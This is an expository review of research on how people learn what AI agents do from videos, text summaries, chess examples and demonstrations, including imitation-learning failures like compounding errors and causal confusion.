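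Learners often most need to know what to look for. Someone who watches Frostbite for 86 seconds can see the igloo grow, notice which objects harm the player and infer the goal from both. Beginners who watched the alternating method of toolmaking could see every blow, but they didn't know that it mattered whether a blow landed on a fresh scar or on the original surface.

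## People predicting an agent's behaviour after watching it or reading about it

People who work beside an agent need to predict what it will do, though they rarely have to do its job themselves. They can prepare by watching the agent or reading about it. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods with 192 people, using the same agents for both. Most people preferred reading, but it did not make them measurably better at recognising an agent.

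### The same agents in text and on video

The agents moved around a grid, looking for a key to unlock a door. The first had a wide view and headed straight for its target. The second saw only a three-by-three patch of the grid, and the third acted at random. A program described what each agent saw and did in 50 games, and a language model condensed the descriptions into a summary. For the video, a program called HIGHLIGHTS picked 20 clips in which the agent's choice mattered most.

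Participants first watched two minutes of one agent and then rated a text and a video summary of it. The text scored higher on all eight scales, which included clarity, accuracy and usefulness, and 75.5% of participants preferred it. In the next test, some participants got only text summaries and the rest only videos, and they matched each summary with one of three 20-second recordings. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives odds ratios of 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so neither format was consistently ahead. Readers were still significantly more confident than viewers about the short-sighted agent (p = 0.0008).

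With about 96 people in each group, the test would fail to detect a true gap of ten percentage points more often than not. Everyone had also seen both summaries of one agent during the rating task, so people in the video group, who were meant to work without the texts, had already read one of them.

Participants' comments suggest why they liked the text. Some wrote that a video left them to interpret the agent themselves, while the text explained why it turned where it did. One was pleased to learn about the agent's "code", such as a strategy of always turning right at a wall. But the agent's policy was a neural network trained by trial and error, so nobody had programmed such a strategy. The language model had been given only the agent's rewards and descriptions of what it observed and did, so any reason it gave was an interpretation. Its descriptions of the behaviour, however, were mostly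 correct. Graduate students who had watched the agents rated the points in the summaries 0.84 out of 1 for correctness on average.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, people identified an agent's goal far better from a video than from a sentence, but the sentence gave only the agent's next action. In a study by Merker and colleagues, people gave a robot more useful demonstrations after hearing what it was unsure about than after watching it, but the study scored those demonstrations, not people's predictions of the robot's behaviour. The content of a summary may therefore matter more than whether it uses words or pictures.

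### Clips of high-stakes moments

Most of what an agent does is of little interest to a viewer. A self-driving car, for example, may sit in traffic for an hour. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) therefore ranks states by importance, which is the gap between the rewards the agent expects from its best and worst actions. It runs the agent in simulation and keeps the clips with the highest importance, up to a fixed number. In the original experiment, it kept five clips from 50 simulated games. Each clip covered 40 states, including ten after the important one, so that viewers could see what led up to the choice and what followed.

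Suppose the hospital robot meets four situations in this order, and there is room for two clips. (The figures for the bed and the second wet floor are invented.)

| Situation | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor with a sign | Turn right: 44 | Turn left: 33 | 11 |
| Bed crossing the corridor | Wait: 46 | Drive on: 37 | 9 |
| Second wet floor with a sign | Turn right: 44 | Turn left: 32 | 12 |
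| Dry floor | Turn left: 48 | Turn right: 44 | 4 |

The program keeps the first two clips until it reaches the second wet floor, which replaces the bed because its value of 12 is higher than the bed's 9. The viewer then sees two clips of wet floors. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids this by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. The second wet floor then replaces the first, and the bed stays.

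Amir and Amir tested the program by asking people which of several Ms. Pac-Man agents should play on their behalf. People were significantly more likely to choose the better player after watching clips the program had selected than after watching random clips or clips from the start of play. They also rated the program's clips as more helpful, and the more varied selection improved their choices further.

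However, people can choose a good player without knowing why it acts as it does. Both summaries of the hospital robot leave out the dry floor, where little is at stake, so a nurse who watches only the selected clips cannot tell whether the robot avoids water, avoids yellow signs or just prefers the corridor on the right.

### Examples for a viewer who infers goals

A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) argues that methods like HIGHLIGHTS ignore what the viewer already believes. Another approach is to assume the viewer infers the agent's rewards from its actions, and to pick the examples that would correct the viewer's beliefs the most.

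Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, did this with a list of hypotheses a viewer might hold. One of their agents was a rescue robot that puts out fires before it picks up patients. A viewer might expect the opposite because the robot drives an ambulance. The program gives each hypothesis $e$ a probability $b(e)$ and updates it with Bayes' rule after the viewer sees action $a$ in state $s$:

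$$b'(e) \propto \pi_e(a \mid s)\, b(e)$$

Here $\pi_e(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the action if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a nurse considers the three explanations of the hospital robot equally likely, and expects each action with a probability of 0.9 if it fits the hypothesis and 0.1 if it does not. The table shows what she should believe after watching one clip:

| Clip | Importance | Avoids water | Avoids signs | Prefers the right |
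|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor, sign: turns right | 11 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Dry floor, no sign: turns left | 4 | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| Dry floor, forgotten sign: turns left | 4 | 82% | 9% | 9% |

She can't learn the reason from the clip with the highest importance, because all three hypotheses predict the same turn. The case with the forgotten sign is the most informative, because it separates features that otherwise occur together. A viewer can therefore learn an agent's reason from its record without words, provided the record contains such a case and someone knows which explanations the viewer is considering.

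That second condition is hard to meet. If the nurse suspects that the robot is avoiding cleaners, and this is not on the list, the program may choose the wrong clip. Qian and Unhelkar acknowledge this difficulty, and in their experiments they generated the hypotheses by rearranging the weights in the agent's reward function. They also let people ask what the agent would do in a state of their choice. People preferred this to seeing only examples chosen by the program, and they built an accurate picture of the agent in less time.

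### Viewers who imitate instead

People may predict an agent's actions by inferring its goals, or they may just find the most similar example and expect the same action. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues wrote a program for each way of learning and chose separate examples for each. The imitating program got individual states chosen so that it could use similarity to guess the agent's actions in as many other states as possible. The goal-inferring program got short sequences that narrowed down the agent's rewards, then used those rewards to predict the agent's actions by planning.

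The researchers then showed each of 147 people one of the two sets and asked them to predict nine of the agent's actions in new states. In one task, the agent chose between combinations of two HIV drugs based on six blood measurements, which people saw as bar charts with the medical names disguised. In the other, it moved around a grid of coloured tiles with different rewards.

| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
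|---|---|---|
| People who described imitating | 78% | 15% |
| People who described inferring goals | one person | 27% |
| People's accuracy, examples for imitators | 45% | 38% |
| People's accuracy, examples for goal-inferrers | 33% | 37% |
| Guessing | 25% | 20% |
| Programs, examples chosen for them | 67% to 78% | 78% to 100% |
| Programs, examples chosen for the other program | 33% | 11% to 22% |

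The imitation model fitted people in the HIV task. They did only slightly better than guessing after seeing examples meant for a viewer who infers goals, and significantly better after seeing examples meant for one who imitates (p < 0.001). In the grid, people varied but tended to infer goals, and the choice of examples made no significant difference. Those who described inferring goals there got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitating, though these groups had only 20 and 11 people. Lage and colleagues suspect that people fall back on imitation in unfamiliar situations. It is also hard to infer an agent's goal without knowing what its actions do, and the effects of a drug are less obvious than those of a step to the left.

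The programs and the people saw the same kinds of examples and predicted the same actions, which makes this a rare direct comparison between people and artificial learners. The programs did far better when the examples suited them. But the comparison favours the programs, because the researchers selected examples and test questions that preserved this pattern, and because the programs used a fixed set of relevant features while people had to decide what to look at. Some people thought the agent in the grid was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions explained that only the colours mattered. In the grid, people did better than the programs when the examples did not suit the programs. People therefore benefited less from well-matched examples, but also depended less on the match.

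### Lessons that increase in difficulty

A robot's behaviour may depend on several rewards and costs at once, and a viewer who sees them all together can easily get lost. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) describes demonstrations that reveal the rewards little by little. This technique, which teachers call scaffolding, relies on the fact that each demonstration rules out some reward functions:

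$$w^\top(\mu_{\text{shown}} - \mu_{\text{other}}) \ge 0$$

Each vector $\mu$ lists the number of steps, muddy squares and other features on a route, and $w$ gives the reward or penalty for each. Under the formula, the route the robot took must be at least as good as the alternative.

Suppose a robot taxi loses one point for each step and an unknown number of points, $m$, for each muddy square. It takes eight steps around the mud instead of six steps through one muddy square, so −8 is at least −6 − $m$, and $m$ is at least 2. On another trip, the taxi takes six steps through one muddy square because the way around would take ten. Now −6 − $m$ is at least −10, so $m$ is at most 4. Someone who watches both trips can work out that the penalty for mud is between 2 and 4 points without being told.

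Earlier experiments found that both scaffolding and feedback on tests between lessons improved people's predictions. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* describes an attempt to improve them further with mistakes. Thirty-nine people learned how two simulated robots behaved, one of them a taxi like this one. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other objects so that people could not rely on what they already knew. After each set of demonstrations, everyone had to predict the robot's route in a new grid:

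- The control group just gave the route.
- The second group also explained its answer in writing.
- The third group first saw a wrong route, based on errors that many people had made in an earlier study. These participants explained what was wrong with it, then gave and explained the right one.

Everyone who answered incorrectly saw the correct route next to their own. They all took a final test straight away, and 30 of them took another one 24 to 36 hours later.

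The results supported none of the six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy on either test, in how much they felt they had learned, or in how taxing they found the lessons. Between the two tests, the groups with written explanations improved and the control group got worse. The abstract presents this as a sign of better retention, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.59 for correct routes and p = 0.23 for the points lost on wrong ones). Each group had only 8 to 12 people left by the second test.

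The explanations people wrote are more informative. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, while only two mostly copied earlier examples. The 15 also predicted the robots' routes better than most of the others, as in the coloured grid. This shows that many people can work out an agent's trade-offs from demonstrations, tests and corrected routes, without anyone explaining them. It doesn't prove that reasoning about rewards and costs improved their predictions, since anyone who has understood a robot will find it easier to explain its choices in terms of costs.

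### Letting people search the record

Viewers who are shown a fixed set of clips cannot check their own ideas about the agent. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search recordings of a driving agent by choosing conditions from menus. For example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. After about ten minutes of training, laypeople could match such queries with videos and descriptions, and around 90% of them answered correctly on four of the six questions.

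A second study tested whether searching helped people find a fault. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tried to cause a collision. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of this, guessed what triggered the change, and checked their guesses. Eight could search, and five had 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS.

The first two clips both showed the car in lane 2 and above another car, so they could not reveal whether one feature or the combination triggered the behaviour. One student searched for clips with the car above another in any lane, then for clips with it in lane 2 but not above another car, and found that the combination was the trigger. Students given selected clips could only hope that a suitable case would appear. One complained that even 100 videos would not help, because they would keep showing the same behaviour.

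| | Search | Selected clips |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before checking (out of 3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after checking (out of 3) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Students who named the exact trigger in the end | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The students who could search were more satisfied and felt more in control, but the evidence that they understood the agent better is weak. A Fisher's exact test on the final answers gives a p-value of about 0.56. The scoring also exaggerates the decline in the other group, because students got two points before checking if the right trigger was among several guesses, but at the end they had to choose one. Amitai and colleagues call the sample small and treat much of the study as observations about how people explore.

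### When ratings and understanding diverge

A search of recordings can find only situations that have already occurred. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to create others in simulation. Their system, AXIS, answers questions such as why a car moved to the left lane. The language model can remove another car from the simulation, or change what that car does, to test whether the first car still changes lanes. If the first car stays in its lane when the other car is removed, the other car was probably the reason for the lane change. After up to ten such tests, the model writes an explanation.

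The researchers tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models. No people took part in the evaluation. Another language model, Claude 3.5, stood in for them. It rated how complete, satisfying, detailed and trustworthy each explanation seemed, and compared it with an expert's explanation. It also used the explanation to predict the car's goal and next action. In each cell, the first figure is for an explanation written without simulations and the second is for AXIS:

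| Model that wrote the explanation | Preference (1 to 5) | Correctness (1 to 5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
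| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, but preference fell for three. The judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which people might consider unnecessary. Without any explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions. A poor explanation can be worse than none, as Llama's explanations without simulations reduced the judge's accuracy on next actions to 27%.

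The individual figures have a standard error of about ten percentage points, and eight of the ten changes in prediction are less than twice that, so they could easily be due to chance. The researchers also picked the best explanation from the rounds of each AXIS run, which gave AXIS an advantage over the single attempt without simulations. AXIS did poorly when another driver behaved irrationally or when a building hid a car, because the language models rarely tested those possibilities. Gyevnár and colleagues propose a study with people as the next step. Until that is done, the results are only weak evidence of what drivers or passengers would understand.

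Studies with people confirm that ratings can mislead in either direction. People preferred text to video, but text did not help them recognise agents significantly better. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new type of summary helped people answer questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks, but people showed only a limited preference for it, possibly because the alternative looked like a familiar flowchart. Ratings and performance agreed in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where summaries and answers in words improved both performance and satisfaction.

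In pilot sessions for the study with erroneous examples, people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed, even though they could learn more from a test that exposed a mistake. This may be one reason why ratings are unreliable.

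## Chess positions used to teach both a network and grandmasters

People can also try to learn from an agent that is better than they are. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its neural network for ideas that seem to be missing from human games. They tried to teach these ideas to a weaker version of the network and to four of the world's best players, using example positions without any explanation in words.

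### Finding an idea inside a network

For any position, AlphaZero's network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who is likely to win. A search program uses these figures to explore possible continuations, called lines. It eventually favours one line, and the researchers assume that an idea, such as gaining space, lies behind this preference.

They look for the idea in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a position to its answer. A concept vector $v$ gives each activation a weight. It has to score each position on the chosen line at least as high as the matching position on a rejected line:

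$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen and the rejected line. The quantity to minimise is the sum of the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as printed, so the program presumably requires some minimum difference.)

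Suppose the network had only two activations. After one move, they are (5, 2) on the chosen line and (3, 4) on the rejected one. After two moves, they are (6, 1) and (4, 0). The first activation is higher on the chosen line both times, so the vector (1, 0), which uses only that activation, satisfies both conditions. The second activation is lower on the chosen line after one move, so (0, 1) fails the first condition. In the real network, each of the two layers the researchers searched has 16,384 activations, and they compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branched off at several points.

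To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers started from positions in which the final version and a slightly weaker one preferred different moves. For teaching examples, they collected other positions in which the same vector, representing one idea, scored the chosen line higher than the alternative at every move. The method doesn't name the idea, and the researchers admit that it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common.

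### Teaching a weaker network

The student was AlphaZero itself at an earlier stage of training. For each concept, the researchers took the latest stage at which it agreed with the final version on the best move in less than 20% of the example positions. Such a student could play chess but did not yet know the concept. They trained it to match the teacher's move probabilities by minimising

$$\sum_{i} \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid x_i)\,\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid x_i)}$$

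where $x_i$ is an example position and $a$ a legal move. Suppose the teacher gives one move a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the student has them the other way round. That position adds 0.83 to the sum. If training brings the student to 0.7 and 0.3, it adds only 0.03.

The student received AlphaZero's probabilities for every legal move, whereas a state-action pair would have shown only the move AlphaZero played. The probabilities came without the lines of play behind them or any reason for AlphaZero's preferences.

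The researchers tested how often the student chose the same move as its teacher in example positions it had not seen. A student may improve just because its teacher is much stronger, so they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with AlphaZero's probabilities. The students trained on a concept's examples learned that concept faster. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. They also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the examples being more instructive in general, not from the particular concept.

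Schut and colleagues used this procedure to keep only concepts that a student network could learn, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They attribute this figure to their rule for choosing the student, so some concepts may have been removed because no suitable student existed rather than because students failed to learn them. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 passed both filters.

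Any comparison with people is biased in the network's favor, because concepts were kept only if a network could learn them from examples, and nobody had checked whether people could.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, though the researchers kept their individual results anonymous. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes the three phases in more detail:

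1. Each grandmaster spent two hours on four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, writing down a move and the thinking behind it.
2. They spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main line and some of its alternatives.
3. They spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts.

Players given three concepts had about ten minutes for each puzzle and five for studying AlphaZero's lines. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written reasoning was wrong.

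The earlier version gives the results as percentages and the published one as numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Percentages | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% → 42% | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% → 58% | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% → 42% | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% → 44% | 1 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 25% → 47% | 11 |

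The figures for the fourth grandmaster are slightly inconsistent. Seven out of 15 is 47%, but both versions give the improvement as six percentage points, which fits a score of seven out of 16. Either way, this player solved one more puzzle than before.

All four players improved, but nearly half of the total gain came from the one who had solved nothing at first. Someone who scores zero partly through bad luck will probably do better the next time without any teaching. Each player also studied different concepts, so we can't tell from the table whether the first grandmaster learned more than the others or just had easier concepts.

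The published version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls the gain statistically significant. The average matches the counts (11 puzzles over 13 concepts), but the standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Any set of whole-number changes that fits this pattern and adds up to 11 has a standard error of at least 0.32, calculated in the usual way. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain would still be significant (p = 0.02), but a simpler test that counts only the eight rises and two falls gives p = 0.11. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept because it had so few participants.

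The grandmaster study also had no control group. The network experiment had one, because some student networks trained on random positions. A comparable group would have been grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions before the final test. Without that group, the players may have improved because they had learned to expect surprising moves, rather than because they had learned the concepts. The researchers accept this possibility but consider it less likely with players this strong, who look for surprising moves anyway.

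### One concept learned and one missed

In one concept, a player improves their own pieces while restricting the opponent's. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

In one of the first puzzles, this grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. If Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defences around Black's king. In one line, White can then give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

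After studying the lines, the grandmaster wrote that the bishop move "is clever as it provokes h6" and that the advanced pawn would give White something to attack. In the final phase, the same player found another subtle bishop move, which forces a black rook to keep defending a pawn before White starts to play on the other side of the board.

A grandmaster failed to learn one concept, which involves staying a pawn behind in return for space and active pieces. In the first phase, the player found AlphaZero's move and, after seeing the lines, explained the plan well, noting that White had compensation for the pawn and Black had "zero counterplay". In the final phase, AlphaZero again stayed a pawn behind and advanced a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could keep the extra pawn with a rook move. In AlphaZero's line, that move leaves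 the rook badly placed, and White's pawn keeps advancing until it weakens Black's position.

This player could explain the idea in one position but did not apply it in another. The earlier version of the paper suggests that the concept may be hard to learn and need more examples. It also mentions that in the final phase, grandmasters often wrote down AlphaZero's move but then chose a different one, perhaps because they fell back on familiar strategies.

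A player could disagree with AlphaZero without making what would ordinarily count as a mistake. In one puzzle, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that this was the worst of the drawing moves in practice, since a human opponent might go wrong if the game continued. AlphaZero calculates its moves against an opponent as strong as itself, so it gains nothing by waiting for errors. The scores therefore measure how well the players anticipated AlphaZero's moves, and not exactly how well they played chess.

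### Experts who explain the moves to themselves

The study is some evidence against the claim that people need to be told in words why an agent acted. If the improvement was real, the grandmasters learned from positions and moves, though with a good deal of help.

The lines of play provided some of the explanation. In the bishop puzzle, AlphaZero's analysis included the grandmaster's own choice, e3, and the moves that would follow it, so a player could compare the two continuations and see what the detour to g5 achieved. This is a contrastive explanation in chess notation, and it happened to address the alternative the player had in mind. The student network received a probability for each move but no such comparison of consequences, so it would have had to infer what made one move better than another.

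The players could also put the moves into words themselves. They had spent decades learning terms such as "compensation" and "counterplay", each of which sums up a pattern that a beginner would have to discover from many games. The researchers asked them to write down their thoughts at every stage, so they were explaining the moves to themselves as they went. Because all the players kept notes and none received a commentary, the study cannot show how much the writing helped or whether a good commentary would have helped more.

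Schut and colleagues left out commentary because a generated description could be wrong and because, they argue, any description in ordinary language will make a new idea resemble old ones. They warn that their own descriptions of the concepts may not capture them fully. They chose grandmasters because they thought only experts at the limits of human knowledge could learn such ideas, and they suggest that other people might need to be taught differently.

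### Ordinary players and a machine's discovery

People without special expertise can learn a machine's strategy from its moves if the strategy is simple enough. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,155 people and, unlike the chess study, included a control group. Players made ten moves through a network of linked nodes, and each link they followed added or subtracted points. Players who avoided every loss could earn at most 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 early on to reach seven gains of 400, for a total of up to 2,650.

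The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the first-generation players were programs trained by Q-learning. Players in later generations chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, knowing only the candidates' average scores. They watched replays of that player's moves in four networks, copied them and then tried the same networks on their own. Finally, they played four new networks, and their moves in these became the replays for the next generation.

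Of the 600 people in groups without programs, only one discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the groups with programs, people in the generation after the programs always learned it. In nine of these 15 groups, it survived to the last generation, whose players had learned from people who had also learned from people.

Everyone also wrote down their strategy, but these texts were not passed on. Even so, about 30% to 50% of the people in each later generation of the groups that included programs described accepting losses on purpose. Much like the grandmasters, they put the strategy into words after learning it from moves. Unlike the grandmasters' concepts, this strategy fits into one sentence, and every link displayed its points. In pilot experiments, strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too hard for people to learn and pass on.

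The experiment partly answers a question left open by the chains of video game players who left messages for each other, by showing that replays can preserve a single simple strategy over several generations. But no group passed on written advice, so it is unclear whether words would have preserved the strategy in the other six.

### Adding words to recommended moves

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared recommended chess moves with and without written explanations. They taught online workers two basic tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once, and in a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Participants had up to ten practice puzzles and then five test puzzles without help. After a mistake in practice, one group saw only the recommended move. A second group also read an empty explanation, such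 as "This move is the most advantageous." A third group saw the move with an informative explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

The empty explanation is a useful control because people may respond well to any text. The researchers predicted that both kinds of explanation would satisfy people equally, but only the informative kind would improve their play. They conclude that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of quality, and that researchers should focus on explanations people can act on. Everyone read a page about forks and pins before the first puzzle, so even this experiment did not test learning without words. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, which would be much harder to do for AlphaZero's concepts.

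Language models can now write commentary on the moves of chess programs, but it often picks out the wrong features. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, had eight models explain why one move was better than another in 100 positions from master games. They turned each idea in an explanation into a small program that returns yes or no for any position, then tested it on positions the model had not seen. A useful idea should be present when the good move has kept its advantage and absent when the advantage is gone. One explanation cited a black pawn on d6. The pawn and the advantage were confounded in the examples, like the water and the yellow sign in the hospital corridor, but the pawn was still there after White had lost the advantage.

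An idea's score was its lowest accuracy across three groups of test positions. Scores averaged 7.9% when the models explained the moves directly, and 23.5% when they first collected ideas that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones and then chose from that collection. Fifteen titled players preferred the second kind of explanation in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. The players judged the explanations but did not take a test of what they had learned from them.

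A record of good moves may not be enough to teach a language model to explain chess either. According to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), records of expert play typically list positions and the moves played, without explanations. The paper's method connects the language model to the internal representations of another model instead of relying on it to learn chess concepts from these records.

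Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, measured whether descriptions help people find good moves. Thirty students solved puzzles from a chess book with no description, with the book's own solution, or with a description that OpenAI's model o3 had written from a chess program's analysis. The researchers also had o3 solve the puzzles. The score is the estimated chance of winning from the final position, after the most damaging of up to three replies at each of the opponent's turns:

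| | Students | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.437 | 0.387 |
| Description by a person | 0.531 | 0.588 |
| Description by o3 | 0.513 | 0.619 |
| Best possible | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both descriptions helped the students, but even the better one closed only about a third of the gap to the best possible score. The students could read the description while they played, so the experiment measured how well they followed advice, not whether they could use the idea later in a new position, as the grandmasters had to.

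In a separate test on 100 other puzzles, o3 scored 0.622 without help, 0.813 with a description in words and 0.851 with the chess program's analysis as a structured list of moves and replies. A list of tactics, such as "fork", made almost no difference (0.611). The description did as well as the full analysis only after o3 had criticised and revised it. The students never received the full analysis, so the study cannot show whether they would have learned more from lines like those the grandmasters studied.

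## Agents that learn the wrong reason from actions and rewards

Agents that learn only from a record of good actions can fail by drifting into states that nobody demonstrated. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn has to continue from where it ends up, perhaps in a corridor that no demonstration covered, whereas a chess student that picks the wrong move in a puzzle goes on to the next puzzle. Agents can also fail in familiar states if they have copied the right action for the wrong reason.

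### Small errors that add up

Behavioural cloning trains an agent on the states its demonstrator visited. Suppose a cloned hospital robot makes 100 decisions on each delivery, and in those states it disagrees with its demonstrator once in 1,000 decisions. If its errors never took it outside those states, it would average one error in every ten deliveries. But if an error takes it down to a basement the demonstrator never visited, the rest of its decisions may be wrong too. In the worst case, all the disagreements happen at the first junction, and the robot makes 100 wrong decisions in one delivery out of ten. That is an average of ten errors per delivery instead of 0.1.

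Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound, which two of them had proved earlier:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost over $T$ steps, $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate $\epsilon$ is how often, on average, the learner disagrees with the expert in states the expert visits. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost can reach 10, as in the example. If the deliveries took twice as many steps, it could reach 40.

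Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to the earlier ones, train a new policy on all of them, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

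$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could always get the robot back on course at a cost of 3, and the error rate was again 0.001, the extra cost would be 0.3 plus a constant that does not depend on the length of the delivery. But some mistakes are permanent. If the robot skids and ruins the parcel, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is then no better than the original one.

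The expert in DAgger never gives a reason, so this failure can be corrected without words. But the agent can no longer learn from recorded actions alone, because someone has to keep supplying the correct actions while it trains.

### Copying a symptom of the action

A policy trained to copy an expert can mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driver braking for a pedestrian. When the driver brakes, a light on the dashboard comes on. Braking lasts for more than one camera image, so the light in one image is a good sign that the driver will brake in the next. A network that relies on the light will predict the recorded actions well, but on the road it will fail to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after the car starts braking. If the researchers covered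 the dashboard, the same network would have to learn from the pedestrian instead, and would drive better even though it had less information.

The light and the braking are confounded, like the yellow sign and the wet floor, but here the driver's actions create the link. Confounding can also come from how people arrange a demonstration. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

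de Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the state in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. The resulting policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly in demonstrations they had not trained on. When they had to act for themselves, they needed many more demonstrations than policies without the extra information, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted the expert better and played worse. The usual check on a cloned policy, which is to compare its predictions with unused demonstrations, therefore cannot detect this fault.

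de Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better than one that did not, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average.

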